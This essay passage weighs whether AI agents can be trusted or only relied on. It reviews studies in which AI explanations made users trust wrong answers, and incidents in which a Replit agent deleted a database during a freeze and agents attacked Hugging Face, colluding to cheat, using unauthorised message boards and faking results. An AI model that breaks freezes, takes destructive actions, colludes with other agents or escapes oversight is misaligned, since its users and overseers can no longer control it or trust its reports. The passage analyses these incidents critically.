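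Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82), and people who trusted the system more were less likely to report an error (−0.45). Park and colleagues conclude that users often trust a system because they agree with its verdict, regardless of flaws in its reasoning. "Regardless" is too strong, because average trust fell by a full point when the reasoning contained a fabrication. The correlations also do not show whether agreeing with the verdict led people to overlook errors or the reverse.

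A confident tone cut the odds of a participant reporting an error by about 39 per cent compared with a neutral tone, but it did not measurably change agreement or trust. Some of that reduction may reflect fewer false reports, since the figure includes participants who read sound reasoning with no error to find.

Even reasonable explanations can lead people to neglect what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. They decided whether to hire an applicant, saw an AI system's recommendation, and decided again, earning money for correct decisions. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the system had the same information, the applicant's education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also learned how well the applicant's personality fitted the job, which counted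 for more than either education or experience. The researchers told them that the system did not have this information.

In those later rounds, participants who saw no reasoning ended up agreeing with the system 77.3 per cent of the time. Brief reasoning raised this to 81.3 per cent and long reasoning to 81.7. The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 per cent without reasoning, but only by 16.2 per cent with brief reasoning and 15.0 per cent with long. Part of this difference may have arisen only because the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first half, which left less room for improvement. But people should not have agreed with the system more often just because it explained a judgement that ignored the most important fact.

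*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, February 2026) tested explanations that defended wrong answers. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 exam questions with an AI system's answers and explanations. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants said their trust rested on the explanation about 65 per cent of the time. In those cases, their average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

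Knowing the subject therefore seems to protect people, but Fan and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of what their trust was based on, and the stockings experiment shows how unreliable such reports can be. The researchers had also discarded the least convincing explanations, so an average wrong explanation might be less convincing than those they tested. The most persuasive explanations tended to look like expert writing, with a neutral tone and references or statistics. Participants trusted wrong answers to hard questions much more than wrong answers to easy ones, so people may be easiest to mislead on the questions where they most need help.

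### The case for mere reliance

These experiments measure how much people say they trust a system, but they do not settle whether people can properly trust it or only rely on it. Philosophers who, like Hatherley, think people can only rely on machines can point to several differences between an agent and an employee.

Annette Baier thought that when we trust someone, we count on her goodwill. Replit's agent wrote that it had violated Lemkin's "explicit trust", but a language model can produce that sentence whether or not it has any concern for him. The agent also has nothing at stake, whereas an employee who deletes a database may lose her job and the respect of her colleagues. Blaming the agent seems pointless too, because in a new conversation it has no record of having done anything wrong unless the software has stored the old one.

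The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description less well. Many wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", and some risked their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to "honor" its commitment, arguing that its own chances were already spoiled and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that fairness was a reason to go ahead and seems to have decided to do so, although METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

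If a colleague behaved like this, we would say that she felt bound by her promise. We can't conclude that about the agent from the transcript, because it also reasoned that it had little left to lose. But the agents behaved as if they had goodwill, stakes and promises, and this helped them cheat together. That makes it harder to claim that such systems have nothing resembling these. The more practical objection for a user is that she has no good reason to expect an agent's apparent goodwill to extend to her.

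### The case for trust

Katherine Hawley's account of trust does not require goodwill, only that someone has a commitment and lives up to it. A coding agent that accepts an order to change nothing has arguably taken on something like a commitment. On this view, Lemkin could say that the agent had let him down, whereas a broken hard disk would only have disappointed him. But the agent may not have committed itself to anything. It received an instruction and produced text acknowledging it, much as a ticket machine displays "Please wait for your change."

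Developers could try to create commitments by training. Suppose a company trains its agent to respect freezes and tests it in thousands of varied projects over several years. Its customers would have good reason to expect the next freeze to hold, and people also come to trust a new colleague by watching what she does. But a colleague who breaks her word is supposed to recognise that she owes somebody something. A trained agent may have only a stable policy, which is a reason to rely on it, without recognising any such obligation.

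An agent's track record is also most informative about the conditions in which the agent built it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the models were working with reduced safeguards and that many had impossible tasks. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks would have been weak evidence of how they would behave in that situation. Training may even have contributed to the failure. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests so readily. METR did not investigate this explanation.

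Trust in the institution behind the agent is easier to defend. A patient can trust a hospital without knowing who will operate on her, and she need not trust the scalpel. California Insider reports that Lemkin himself complained that he would never trust Replit again. Replit consists of people who can care about customers or fail to, and who can make promises and may lose money if they break them. This makes them capable of deserving trust, whether or not they do.

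Replit's response also shows that such trust need not depend much on the agent. Masad said that a deletion like this "should never be possible", and the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. If that separation works, customers are trusting Replit to maintain it, and whether the agent obeys a freeze matters much less.

### What answerability requires

Someone is answerable for an act if others can demand her reasons and she has to reply, accept the consequences and put things right. This goes beyond Dun & Bradstreet's legal duty to explain in the phone contract case. Being answerable requires an agent that continues to exist, consequences if it breaks its word, and somebody who has to repair the damage.

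An operator can supply some continuity by storing transcripts, keeping old versions of a model and giving each agent a fixed identity. The Hugging Face agents did a little of this themselves when the one that had started the main exchange of messages sent its notes to a newcomer, which had the same task and a larger budget and took over the work. A successor with such notes can know what its predecessor promised, but it might not treat the promise as its own. When a manager leaves a company, her successor has to honour the contracts she signed because they bind the company. An agent's promises would likewise need to bind a company, so that the agent's successor had to honour them.

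Keeping a system available for questioning can also conflict with safety. Deactivating the research model after the attack was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could not question or test the model when investigating its motives.

The operator can retrain, restrict or withdraw an agent that breaks its word. This protects later users, but it is closer to repairing a product than to holding someone to account, unless the prospect of these measures had given the agent a reason to keep its word. The more familiar consequences, such as refunds, lost customers and lawsuits, fall on the company and can be too small. Masad offered Lemkin a refund, which might have been poor compensation if the data had really been gone.

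People at the company can also be to blame. According to METR, OpenAI has disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused a number of evaluations while it dealt with a weakness they had exploited. It approved restarting them on 7 July, and the attack followed within days. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails in the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Perhaps nobody foresaw an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but people decided to restart the tests under those conditions, and others can ask them why.

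An operator can contribute most through repair. An agent might be able to restore a database, but it has no money for compensation and no authority to change how a company works. Replit had the backups, paid for the fixes and added a mode in which customers can plan with the agent without letting it change their code. OpenAI's plan includes stricter network protections, closer monitoring of chains of thought, changes to training and a better process for responding to incidents.

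An operator that explains its own failure has an interest in the conclusion. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, and it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. METR could not run the main model at OpenAI, and its investigation did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training.

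X could have explained why Grok's account was suspended without any research into language models, because it had suspended the account itself and was in the best position to find out the reason. A short public statement from X would have been more useful than all of Grok's answers.
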